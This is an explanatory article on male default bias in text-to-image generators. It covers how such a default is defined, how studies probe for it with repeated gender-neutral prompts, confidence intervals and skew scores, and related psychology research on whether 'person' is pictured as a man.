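# Male default bias in text-to-image models under gender-neutral prompts: how it is detected and why its meaning depends on context

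## What does a gender-neutral prompt leave the model to decide?

Male default bias is a repeated tendency of text-to-image models to depict people as men when a request leaves gender open. A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion is one such model, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both include one. A prompt is gender-neutral when it mentions a person without stating that person's gender or marking it through grammar. For example, "a person reading" is gender-neutral, but "a woman reading" and "a person reading his newspaper" are not.

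A picture of a man or a woman would satisfy a request for "a person reading" equally well, so a single picture cannot reveal a male default. The tendency becomes visible only across many pictures, because of how the model generates them.

### From noise to picture

Most image generators use diffusion, the dominant approach to the task according to *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026). Developers take existing pictures, add random noise to them (something like the static on an old television) and train a neural network to predict the noise they added. A network that can predict noise can also help to remove it, so generation runs the other way. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) sets out the principle, which comes down to a short procedure:

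1. The system converts the prompt into numbers that the network can use.
2. It fills an image with pure random noise.
3. The network takes in the noisy image and the prompt's numbers and estimates in which direction a clean image lies. The system moves the image a small step that way, which leaves it slightly less noisy.
4. The system repeats the estimate and the small step until a clean picture remains.

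Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and expands the result at the end.

At each step, the network points towards the average of the clean images that would fit both the prompt and the current noisy image, as *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) explains for a variant called flow matching. Pure static fits almost any image, so at the start the average for "a person reading" blends many possible readers. Each step narrows the range of images that fit, until the blur becomes a figure with a jaw, a haircut and a shirt collar. The procedure has no built-in stopping point at which the figure is a person but not yet a man or a woman.

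Some systems build the picture in pieces instead. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, unlike the company's earlier DALL-E, which used diffusion. Heise's *Image generator from GPT-4o* explains that the model produces a sequence of tokens, which are codes for parts of the image, and a separate decoder network translates the sequence into a picture. The probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. Hybrids of the two methods exist, and companies do not always reveal which method a product uses. OpenAI declined to do so for ChatGPT Images 2.0, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). The choice of method matters little for questions about gender, because a second run can produce a different person with either one. A diffusion model gets its randomness mainly from the starting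 noise, while a token-by-token generator gets it mainly from picking each token among several likely candidates.

### One prompt, many pictures

Software generates random noise from a number called the seed. *Seed Selection for Human-Oriented Image Reconstruction via Guided Diffusion* (2025) states that the seed in a diffusion model controls the starting noise and any noise added later. Repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same image. A new seed gives a new image, and consumer products generally pick a new seed for each request without notifying the user.

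*Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of generating five pictures of tulips by running the model five times with the same prompt, each time starting from a separate sample of noise. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the noise strongly influences the colours and poses of the final picture, whatever the prompt is about.

A model therefore produces a distribution of pictures for "a person reading", some likely and others rare. If a model draws a man in 70% of runs, three users in ten will see a woman on their first try and may conclude that the model has no male default. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran each prompt 400 times on each of two commercial models to estimate the distribution of outputs, which a handful of examples would not have shown.

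Randomness does not guarantee variety, though. Trained diffusion models can collapse towards similar images, a problem that *It's Never Too Late* (2026) addresses by changing the starting noise. OpenAI ran underspecified prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor" twenty times each and counted how many prompts produced more than one gender. Among prompts about individuals, 46% did so with GPT-4o's image generator and 35% with DALL-E 3. So for more than half of these prompts, all twenty images showed the same gender, although the pose, lighting and face may have varied.

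### What the words leave out

The gap between what a prompt says and what an image has to show is called underspecification. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) gave an early, detailed account of it for image generators in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. They argue that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information. A sentence about a person may not mention their hair, for example. Pictures omit different information, such as the person's name, so turning a description into a picture, or a picture into a description, requires adding something.

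"A person reading" could describe a teenager with a phone on a bus or a pensioner with a hardback in a garden. The prompt doesn't specify gender, age, skin colour, clothing, a room or even a book. A photorealistic picture must show most of these, and it must also have a camera angle and a light source. Some additions are harmless because almost everyone would make them. Hutchinson and colleagues mention clothes, which people in pictures normally wear, and the cutting instrument implied by "a monkey cutting a cake". Other additions depend on where one lives, such as what counts as breakfast or a pet. Gender fits neither group, because reading doesn't imply a gender and local knowledge wouldn't settle it.

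Underspecification differs from ordinary ambiguity. "The man picked up the bat" is ambiguous because "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and knowing which one the speaker meant resolves the ambiguity. The prompt "a person reading" has one meaning but leaves the person's gender open. The user may not have had a gender in mind, so there may be no intended gender for the model to infer.

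English grammar does not require a writer to state the gender of the people in a scene, but many other languages make gender harder to leave out, so a literal translation of a gender-neutral English prompt may not be gender-neutral. *Beyond Content* (2025) compared English prompts with prompts in languages that mark gender on the noun. For grammatically masculine French words for personal traits, the image generator Flux drew men in 20% of images from the English prompt and 87% from the French one. Feminine grammar had a less consistent effect. It lowered the share of men from 100% to 57% with Flux, but DALL-E 3 and another generator, Ideogram, still drew only men.

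When a prompt leaves a detail unspecified, Hutchinson and colleagues expect the model to rely on correlations in its training data. Their example is "a boss addressing workers", which may well produce a masculine boss. Developers can also influence the result by retraining the model or rewriting the prompt before it reaches the generator.

### Ways to fill the gap

If a model draws the same gender every time, each image fits the prompt, but the set leaves out the other genders the prompt allows.

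The model can instead vary gender from run to run. Hutchinson and colleagues propose a version of this called "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", in which the system returns a set of images covering the possible interpretations. A user who receives four images of a reader at once can see the range, but if a product returns one image per request, the range is spread over many users, each of whom sees a single reader. Newer systems make sets easier to produce. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can generate several images from one prompt. The proposal leaves open which possibilities the set should include and in what proportions. OpenAI said in 2025 that it wanted its generator to reflect "a relevant range of possibilities" rather than only the most common demographics, and added that its data did not suggest one correct balance.

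Another response is to keep the picture as vague as the words, which Hutchinson and colleagues call "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". A stick figure with a book would do, and so might a reader who faces away from the viewer or is blurred in the background. Hutchinson and colleagues judge that making an image as vague as its prompt is often extremely difficult or impossible, and they consider a diverse set of images more practical.

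Finally, the system can ask the user, but questions take time, so a good assistant has to choose which ones to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best result it can expect without asking. In its example of a family having breakfast, the wood of the table matters if the picture is for a furniture catalogue and hardly at all otherwise. By the same reasoning, the gender of a reader in the picture is worth asking about for the cover of a biography, but perhaps not for a placeholder on a draft slide.

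The researchers trained a language model to ask such questions and tested it with 76 people over 456 sessions. Participants came closer to their target image, with fewer questions and in less time. But they had a reference image to match, so they had answers ready. A user who types "a person reading" may never have thought about the reader's gender, and would then make that choice only when asked. The form of the question could also influence that choice. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), 64 participants refined images by answering visual questions, choosing an offered option 645 times and writing their own answer 31 times. A question that offered only "man" and "woman" would probably get few other replies.

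### Why a photograph seldom stays neutral

The word "person" can be used without suggesting any particular body, but a realistic picture of a person has to show at least part of one. Viewers easily read gender from faces, hair, clothes and build. Showing the figure from behind hides the face but leaves the other cues visible. A close-up of two hands on a page hides more, but shows little of the person.

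Image generators seem to produce few figures of uncertain gender, even when the prompt allows them. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated 15,000 photorealistic portraits of hospital staff with six models and sorted them into male and female by eye. They encountered no androgynous figures and replaced only 68 images, mainly because those showed two people or nobody. Other viewers might have hesitated over some faces, and the prompts named professions such as nurse and surgeon, which carry gender associations. Still, if realistic generators often produced figures of uncertain gender, some should have appeared among 15,000 portraits.

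The design of such studies contributes to this. Vandewiele and colleagues asked for "ultra realistic photography" because a few of their trial images had come out in other styles, and Balestri added "photorealistic" to each prompt to avoid illustrations and stylised characters. Asking for realism makes the images easier to compare, but it also rules out stick figures and most similarly simple drawings, so these studies measure what a model draws when it has to draw someone in detail.

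### Perceived gender

Perceived gender is the gender a viewer or program assigns to a depicted figure from its appearance. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or some other gender. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, treat the two as separate aspects of gender, alongside bodily attributes and gender roles. The two can differ for a real person in a photograph, so a viewer who judges by appearance may get that person's gender wrong.

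*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) points out that social categories belong to people living in the world, so an invented figure in a generated image has no actual identity that a viewer could get wrong. "The model drew a man" is thus shorthand for "the model drew a figure that viewers take for a man", and viewers and programs can disagree about whether a figure looks like a man.

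Most studies use two gender categories. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found 6 that looked beyond men and women. A few studies add a neutral or a nonbinary category, according to *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024). The use of two categories is usually defended on practical grounds. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) argues that visual cues are a poor guide to nonbinary identity, because an annotator would have to interpret how a person expresses gender, and such interpretations are subjective, depend on cultural context and do not directly reveal identity. It also notes that human annotators of FACET, a collection of labelled photographs, used "nonbinary" for less than 1% of their perceived-gender labels, though that figure may reflect the annotators'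 habits as much as the people in the photographs.

Dong and Wang distinguish sexism against women and femininity from sexism against people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people. They argue that labelling people as male or female by appearance can validly measure the first kind but not the second, and that the labelling itself reinforces the idea that gender is binary and can be read from a face. A generator that drew equal numbers of conventionally masculine men and conventionally feminine women would look balanced in a two-way count, even if it never drew anyone whose appearance fell outside both conventions.

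## When do generated images show a male default?

Whether a batch of images shows a male default depends on how many men and women appear in it and on how "default" is defined. The count is usually expressed as the male share, which is the number of images labelled male divided by the number labelled male or female. If a model produces 100 images of "a person", of which 60 show a man, 30 show a woman and 10 show a figure too distant to judge, the male share is 60 out of 90, or 67%.

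"Male default" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a model has a male default if it draws men more than half the time for a bare prompt, which gives no role, trait, activity or setting. "A person" and "a human being" are bare prompts, but "a person at a bus stop" is not, because it gives a setting. In the broad sense, a model has a male default if it draws more men than a stated baseline across many gender-neutral prompts, including prompts that name jobs, hobbies or places. The baseline might be an even split or, for a job, the share of men in that job, and a model can have a male default by one baseline but not by the other.

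The same calculation applies to both senses. For each prompt, the excess of men is *s* − *b*, where *s* is the male share and *b* is the baseline. A broad default requires a positive average excess over the whole set of prompts. The excess should also appear for many of the prompts, since a few extreme ones could produce a positive average on their own. In the narrow sense, the set contains only bare prompts and *b* is always 50%.

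### Which sense researchers use

Wan and colleagues have a category close to the narrow sense, bias in "default generation", meaning a tendency to portray one gender when the prompt is something like "a person" or "a face". They list eight papers in this category and 23 that study occupations. In December 2025, *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) noted that most work on evaluating and reducing bias still relied on occupational prompts.

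Wu and colleagues use "context-to-gender bias" to mean that gender-neutral prompts do not produce women and men with equal probability. This matches the broad sense of male default with an even split as the baseline, except that it also covers a skew toward women.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study to use the broad sense, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations, and generated 200 images per prompt with each of five models. They concluded that men are "the general default", except in stereotypically feminine scenes.

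Because so many studies use job prompts, a paper that reports a male default may have no evidence about the prompt "a person". A model could also have a male default in the broad sense only, if it drew women for "a person" but men for most occupations.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), by the same three researchers as Wu and colleagues' survey, compared images from neutral prompts with images from masculine and feminine versions of those prompts. The neutral images, and the objects in them, were consistently more similar to the masculine ones than to the feminine ones. This method can detect a masculine setting that a count of people would miss, but it does not show that most of the people pictured are men. A picture of a woman in a garage might resemble the masculine images because of the garage.

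### Stereotypes, amplification and presentation

A gender stereotype links one gender to a particular role, trait, activity or object, and it can exist without a male default. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, generated portraits with DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Across the three platforms, 73% of the 192 portraits of "a person" showed women, but 77% of the portraits of "a competent person" showed men. This reversal suggests a link between competence and men. Adding "warm" instead made almost no difference, as 71% of those portraits showed women.

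Amplification means that a model exaggerates a real-world imbalance, so showing it requires a figure for that imbalance. About 59% of dental technicians in the United States are women, according to the labour statistics that Girrbach and colleagues used. Three of the five models they tested drew women in at least 70% of images of dental technicians. Those models amplified a female majority, so amplification does not always favour men. The same three models also drew women in at least 70% of images of dentists, which reverses the real imbalance rather than amplifying it, since only about 40% of US dentists are women.

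A generator could draw as many women as men and still present them differently. Weinmann and colleagues studied these differences in presentation with prompts for "a man" and "a woman". Because these prompts specify gender, they cannot reveal a default. Men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average and women's 10%. Women tilted their heads further (7.7 degrees versus 5.6) and smiled more intensely on the two platforms that produced smiling portraits. However, Stable Diffusion showed no difference in face size, and Midjourney showed none in head tilt.

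### Hard cases

A single image of a man does not show a male default in either sense, because a default is a repeated tendency. Weinmann and colleagues likewise call a departure from equality algorithmic bias only if it occurs systematically and repeatedly.

Twelve men in 20 images is weak evidence of a male default. The male share is 60%, but an unbiased model would draw 12 or more men in 20 images about one time in four. Similarly, Midjourney drew 37 men in 64 portraits of "a competent person", or 58%, and Weinmann and colleagues could not distinguish the result from an even split. A larger batch can give clearer evidence. With 400 images, an unbiased model would reach 60% men less than once in 10,000 batches.

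A large enough batch of images could also confirm a male share of 51%, which would meet the definition of a default but hardly be noticeable. A report of a male default therefore needs to include the size of the male share. Girrbach and colleagues call a prompt male-dominated only when at least 70% of its images show men, and male-leaning when the share is between 50% and 70%.

If a model draws only men for "a plumber", this is not a male default in the narrow sense, because the prompt names a job. The images fit a stereotype, and whether they also count as evidence of a male default in the broad sense depends on the baseline. Against an even split, the excess of men is 50 percentage points. If 97% of plumbers were men, the excess over the workforce would be only 3 points, and a model that matched the workforce would still draw only men in more than half of all sets of 20 images. One job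 is also too few to establish a broad default. Girrbach and colleagues found almost no women in images of installer jobs but 96% women in images of nursing jobs, so a researcher who tested a single occupation could find a strong skew towards either men or women, depending on the job.

Results can also differ between bare prompts. Balestri found that OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99% of images for "a human being", 92% for "an individual", 64% for "a person" and 28% for "someone", although people commonly treat these phrases as interchangeable. By the narrow definition, the model has a male default for the first three wordings and a female majority for the fourth. All four wordings together give 71% men, but "a person" and "someone" alone give 46%, so the average depends on which phrases the researcher chooses. It is therefore more accurate to report the default separately for each wording.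 Not every model is this sensitive to wording. Girrbach and colleagues varied the openings of their prompts, using "someone" and "a friend" among others, and found no significant skew.

The last case is a model that draws men in most settings but women in scenes of care. In Girrbach and colleagues' results, women appeared in 88% of images of baby care and 2% of images of football. The model has a broad male default with stereotyped exceptions. With stereotypes alone, the feminine and masculine scenes might roughly cancel out, and scenes with no strong association would split evenly. But among the places tested, even the most female group, schools, reached only 68% women, while car-related places had 7% and parking and storage 10%. Prompts that paired a person with an everyday object clustered around 40% women, with few extremes.

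The result still depends on the list of prompts. Girrbach and colleagues took their activities from US workers' descriptions of what they had recently done, and their occupations from a government list that gives rare and common jobs equal weight. The same models would produce more images of women if the list had more crafts and fewer machine operators.

### Is "person" heard as "man"?

The idea that men stand for people in general, which researchers call androcentrism, is much older than image generators. English speakers have long used "he" for a person of unknown gender and "man" for humanity, and many still say "guys" to a mixed group. These words, called generic masculines, are supposed to include everyone but tend to bring men to mind.

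*Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces* (Kunst, Juettemeier and colleagues, 2023) reviews several studies in which the effect goes beyond these words. In a 1990 study by Gastil, fewer than 100 US students read sentences aloud and described the image that came to mind. The male students pictured mainly men even when the sentence used "they". Hamilton found in 1991 that US English speakers tended to describe male characters with general words such as "person" and female characters with words such as "woman". When Bailey and LaFrance asked people in 2016 to name a typical person, men almost always named a man, while about half of the women did.

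Pictures meant to be neutral can have the same problem. *Anonymously male* reports a study in which 50 people rated the placeholder icons that social media sites show for users without a profile photo. Overall, participants saw the icons as more male than gender-neutral.

In these studies, fairly small groups of people responded to a task. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, looked for the pattern in ordinary writing instead. They used a collection of more than 630 billion words from almost three billion web pages, mostly in English. An algorithm had represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, called a word embedding, based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings, and cosine similarity measures how similar they are, with a maximum of 1. For example, "scientist" scores 0.767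 with "researcher" but only 0.204 with "smart".

The researchers compiled 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", 38 words for women, and 36 for men. They then measured how similar the words for people were to each gendered list. The words for people were closer to the words for men by an average of 0.017. That distance is small on the scale, but it amounts to 0.47 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect in psychology. Earlier work on word embeddings found a much larger effect, 1.24, for the association of science with men and the arts with women.

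Bailey and colleagues also tested two lists of traits, with 538 and 178 words, and a list of 252 verbs for what people do. All three lists were closer to the words for men, with smaller effects of 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations.

The trait lists helped to separate a default from a stereotype. If the words for men and women differed only through stereotypes, the pattern should be symmetrical, with "brave" closer to words for men and "compassionate" closer to words for women. But if "man" partly means "person", words for men should be about equally close to masculine and feminine traits, and only words for women should be closer to the feminine ones. Bailey and colleagues found this asymmetry in both trait lists and in the verbs. It resembles the images in which men appear almost everywhere and women mainly in feminine scenes.

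The pattern remained when the researchers removed generic masculines from their word lists, so it doesn't seem to arise only because a "he" that means "anyone" naturally appears near words for people. It also appeared with a different embedding method and in a collection of biomedical texts. Word frequency doesn't seem to explain it either, since words for men did not occur significantly more often than words for women. The study leaves open whether men's writing contributes more to the pattern than women's, and whether it holds in other languages.

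Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, so writing on the web is relevant to them. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, applies the word "person" more readily to men's faces than to women's. But word use is not direct evidence of what people picture, and an experiment on imagined faces produced the opposite result.

### The imagined face of a person

Kunst and colleagues preregistered the prediction that they would find a male bias. They recruited 645 university students in China, Ghana, Norway, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States, countries that differ widely in gender equality. They predicted that the bias would be stronger in less equal countries, among men and among people with sexist attitudes.

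Their method, reverse correlation, draws out a mental image without asking for a description:

1. The researchers blended photographs of men and women into one average face.
2. They covered copies of this face with random visual noise, which made each copy look slightly different.
3. Each participant saw 300 pairs of noisy faces and chose the one in each pair that looked more like "a typical person".
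4. The researchers averaged the noise from the chosen faces and added it back to the original face. The result approximates the face the participant had in mind.

Software from Microsoft then labelled each resulting face as a man or a woman. It labelled the vast majority as women in all six countries; the reported test statistic corresponds to 608 of the 645 faces, or 94%. The share did not differ significantly between countries, and neither participants' sexist attitudes nor their gender made a significant difference to the labels. To check whether noise made the software favour women, the researchers gave it noisy versions of a clearly male and a clearly female face, and it made no mistakes.

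Forty human raters in the United States gave more moderate answers than the software. They scored every face from 1 (definitely a man) to 11 (definitely a woman). The original noisy faces averaged 4.95, slightly on the male side of the midpoint of 6. Faces from male participants scored about 0.5 points higher and faces from female participants about 0.7 points higher, which puts their averages at roughly 5.4 and 5.7, still just below the midpoint. The raters agreed that participants had made the faces look more female, but unlike the software, they did not see most of the results as plainly female.

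A second preregistered study addressed the possibility that the method makes every face look feminine. 115 US students completed the task three times, choosing the faces that looked most like a person, a woman and a man, so any feminising effect of the method should have influenced all three images. The noise pattern for "person" correlated slightly with the pattern for "woman" (0.07) and hardly at all with the pattern for "man" (0.01). The difference came from women, whose correlations were 0.12 and −0.01. Among men, the two correlations were about equal.

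The result replicated, but the signal was weak in both studies. Each image differed little from what random choices would produce, according to a standard measure. Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that many participants may have chosen largely at random, perhaps because they had no clear picture of a typical person. All participants worked from the same white face, so the findings may apply mainly to how people imagine a white person.

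Kunst and colleagues distinguish between a prototypical person and a default face to reconcile their results with the earlier research. The prototypical person is the example that comes to mind when people think of a person in general, and it may be a man. The default face is what people picture when they have to imagine a face, and it may look more like a woman's. Someone could therefore name a man as a typical person and still choose the more feminine of two blurred faces.

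Kunst and colleagues offer some explanations for a female default face, which they describe as speculative and did not test in the two studies. Beards and other masculine features appear only on some adult men, whereas large eyes, which people associate with women, are also common in children. Visual media may make women's faces especially prominent. People also tend to associate both average faces and women's faces with happiness and trustworthiness.

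The distinction could matter for image generators because a portrait centres on the face, unlike a picture of a person in a scene. In Weinmann and colleagues' study, portraits of "a person" were mostly female, which would fit a female default face. However, Weinmann and colleagues suggest another explanation, that developers had already adjusted the systems to show more women.

*A consistent but highly varied androcentric bias in the visual representation of “typical” faces* (2026) casts doubt on the female default face. It used AI to produce photorealistic faces in place of noisy ones. Across two studies, the group's average image of a typical person looked male, in line with the older research. Individuals differed widely, both in the faces they imagined and in their explicit judgements of who is typical, so the average face can look male even when many people picture someone else.

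## How do repeated prompts reveal a default?

Researchers can test an image generator for a default by running a fixed set of prompts, called a probe, many times each and counting what the model draws when nobody specifies a gender. By contrast, psychologists have to infer how someone pictures "a person" from indirect evidence, such as choices between blurred faces. Most of the difficulty with a probe is in making sure the count reflects a stable tendency of the model rather than odd wording, a stray setting or chance.

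### Running a probe

To test for a male default in the narrow sense, a researcher starts with several bare prompts that mean the same thing, such as "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Using several wordings guards against mistaking the effect of one wording for a general default. The researcher also has to check each prompt for words that indicate gender. In *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) took neutral prompts from existing picture captions. They kept only those that contained "person" or "people" and no other word for a human, which excluded a caption about a person and a boy playing badminton.

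Some prompts need extra words to produce pictures that are easy to count. When Vandewiele and colleagues asked for "a surgeon", they often got a group, so they asked for "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), an audit of 27 image generators, uses prompts for a person facing the camera with the full face visible. But extra words can also change the share of men. With FLUX.1, Vandewiele and colleagues got men in 67% of "corporate" portraits of surgeons and in 5% of "beautiful" ones. The safest approach is therefore to add the same words to every prompt and check the results against a small run without them.

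The next step is to fix and record the settings, including the model version, the date and the image size. Otherwise, a difference between the results of two prompts could come from the settings or from a company update between the two runs. Balestri used the versions available on 28 January 2026, fixed the image size and left everything else at its default, as most users would.

Each image should come from a fresh session, because in a chat the model may use earlier messages, so the first picture could influence the second. Researchers can avoid this by sending separate requests through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Each image for a prompt also needs its own seed, but the seeds don't have to be random. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, made ten images per prompt from fixed seeds so that others could reproduce the images.

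A human annotator or a labelling program then records the perceived gender of each figure. An annotator who knows that the prompt was "a surgeon" may more readily label a masked figure as a man. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) therefore hid the prompt and the model's name from their annotators and shuffled the images. It also helps to decide in advance how to handle images that are hard to label. Balestri planned to use only the largest face in each image, whereas Vandewiele and colleagues generated replacements. Labels can still be wrong, and generating more images does not correct these errors.

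Finally, the researcher calculates the male share *s* for each prompt from the numbers of male (*M*) and female (*F*) labels:

*s* = *M* / (*M* + *F*)

Averaging comes last because a figure pooled across models can hide each model's default. Balestri's 3,200 images were 38.5% male overall, but men appeared in 71% of one model's images and 6% of the other's.

### Prompts that change on the way

Commercial products may edit a researcher's prompt before it reaches the image generator. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, explain that systems from companies such as OpenAI and Google first pass the prompt through a language model, which may expand, translate or otherwise change it. Users typically cannot switch this off. They can see the edited prompt through the API but not on the website, and xAI withdrew access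 to its edited prompts before the team could study them.

If a language model rewrites "a person" as "a young woman in a sunlit café" before the prompt reaches the image generator, the generator never receives a gender-neutral prompt. The share of images showing men would still be accurate for the product as a whole, but it would not show how the generator handles an unspecified gender. Where the rewritten prompts are available, a researcher can save them and count how many state a gender.

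Urman and colleagues also isolated the effect of the editing. They gave two open models without an editing step both the original prompts and the versions edited for GPT Image 1.5, keeping all other settings the same. They studied national culture rather than gender. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian images only with the edited prompts, which suggests the editing was the source of that stereotype. They note that the same comparison would work for gender stereotypes about jobs.

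Vandewiele and colleagues avoided hidden editing by running downloadable models on their own computers. Even these models can contain instructions the user did not write. Park and colleagues studied several recent models, including Qwen-Image, which Vandewiele and colleagues also tested. These models interpret prompts with a built-in language model that follows default instructions. When Park and colleagues decoded the internal representation of neutral job prompts back into text, they often found gendered words. These words were much rarer without the default instructions. A researcher with a local copy can at least run the repeated prompts both with and without those instructions.

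### How many images are enough?

With 14 men in 20 images, the male share is 70%, but another 20 images could easily give a different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the model's true share in about 95% of repeated probes. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for small samples:

[*s* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) )] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

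Here *n* is the number of labelled images and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 14 men in 20 images, a share of 70%, the formula gives 66.8% plus or minus 18.7 points, or about 48% to 85%. This range includes 50%, so the result is compatible with a model that has no male default. For 280 men in 400 images, the share is still 70%, but the interval is about 65% to 74%, roughly a quarter as wide.

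A simpler textbook formula, *s* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), fails when every image shows a man. It gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that even 20 images can prove the model never draws women. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 men in 20 images, and from 57% to 100% for five men in five images. The wider interval matters for studies that spread their images over many prompts. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* uses 51,300 images in total but only five for each combination of terms in its main set, so its results are far more reliable for broad patterns than for any single combination.

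Pooling can also make a result look more certain than it is. In Balestri's data, GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 1,130 of 1,600 images, which gives an interval of about 68% to 73% for the share of men. Yet that share ranged from 28% to 99% across the four wordings. The narrow interval applies only to rerunning the same four prompts, because a prediction for a fifth wording would rest on a sample of four wordings, not 1,600 images. Kolli and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole occupations, rather than single images, when they estimated their uncertainty.

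### Scores without a direction

Many studies report a score for how uneven the results are instead of a male share. *BAFIS* (2026), a study of occupational bias, describes the mean absolute deviation as a common choice. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) gives this formula for it:

MAD = (1/*N*) Σ |*x*ᵢ − 1/*N*|

*N* is the number of categories and *x*ᵢ is the share of images in category *i*. With two genders, the formula reduces to the distance between the male share and 0.5, so its value ranges from 0 to 0.5.

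Another type of score uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of images is spread over the categories. Kolli and colleagues calculate concentration as

1 − *H* / log *N*, where *H* = −Σ *x*ᵢ log *x*ᵢ

The result is 0 when all categories are equally common and 1 when every image falls into the same one. For two genders, the scores work out as follows:

| Male share | Mean absolute deviation | Entropy-based concentration |
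|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 94% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 6% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1 |

A model that draws 94% men gets the same scores as one that draws 94% women, so these scores can't establish a male default without the male share. For example, *BAFIS* reports a deviation of 0.195 for DALL-E 3, the lowest of the models it tested, but this number alone doesn't show which gender the model favoured.

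*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024) scores how far each prompt's results are from an even gender split before averaging, so skews in opposite directions cannot cancel out. If a model draws only women as nurses and only men as surgeons, the average deviation is 0.5, the maximum, even though the average male share is 50%.

However, chance alone raises the scores when there are few images per prompt. A perfectly balanced model usually won't draw exactly five men in ten images, and a surplus of women raises the score as much as a surplus of men. Such a model would deviate from an even split by about 0.12 on average with ten images per prompt, and by about 0.02 with 400. Scores based on different numbers of images per prompt are therefore not directly comparable.

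### Comparing neutral prompts with gendered ones

*Stable Diffusion Exposed*, which Wu and colleagues developed further in a 2025 article, started with about 73,000 neutral prompts. The researchers made feminine and masculine versions of each prompt by changing "person" to "woman" or "man", or by adding "female" or "male" before a profession. All three versions used the same seed, so any differences between the images come from the changed wording.

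The researchers used several neural networks to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then compared the lists with cosine similarity, the measure that Bailey and colleagues applied to words. They also compared the pictures more directly, for instance by their structure. By every measure, the neutral pictures were closer to the masculine ones, across five collections of prompts and three versions of Stable Diffusion.

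The differences were small, though. In one comparison from *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, neutral pictures had a similarity of 0.808 with masculine pictures and 0.794 with feminine ones. For the objects in the pictures, the gap was between 0.014 and 0.043 in all 15 combinations of model and prompt collection. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of 0.03 can't be converted into a number of men.

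The objects are more informative. Wu and colleagues found that objects named in the prompt appeared about equally often for each gender, whereas objects the model added on its own did not. For each object, they calculated the share of its appearances that came from masculine prompts. This score shows which gender an object is associated with, from 0 if it appeared only with feminine prompts to 1 if it appeared only with masculine ones.

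The three versions of Stable Diffusion are now several years old, but newer studies use similar comparisons. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compares pictures of objects, such as cars and laptops, generated from a neutral prompt with pictures generated from prompts that mention an age, gender or ethnicity. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) includes a neutral, a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped version of each prompt.

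### Searching for prompts that bring out a skew

An ordinary probe can find a skew only for prompts that someone thought to include. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* introduces a program that looks for ordinary-sounding prompts that produce mostly men or mostly women. A language model writes each prompt piece by piece, under instructions not to mention gender. To find prompts that produce men, the program looks for a high value of

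log(probability of the wording) + *λ* log(average probability of a man)

The program scores each partial prompt in two parts. The first part favours natural sentences. The second comes from a simple classifier that uses the image generator's internal activity partway through generation to estimate whether the figure will be a man. The program averages this estimate over ten noise samples so that no single sample has much influence. The number *λ* sets the weight of the second part relative to the first. At each step, the program keeps the ten best partial prompts and extends them.

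The researchers produced 100 prompts with each method, removed those that revealed gender and generated ten images from each of the rest. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and, among others, a version that had undergone extra training to reduce bias. For prompts aimed at men, the male shares were:

| Source of the prompts | Original model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Job prompts written by people | 53% | 49% |
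| Language model with no target gender | 69% | 59% |
| Language model asked to hint at men | 85% | 73% |
| Automated search | 91% | 76% |
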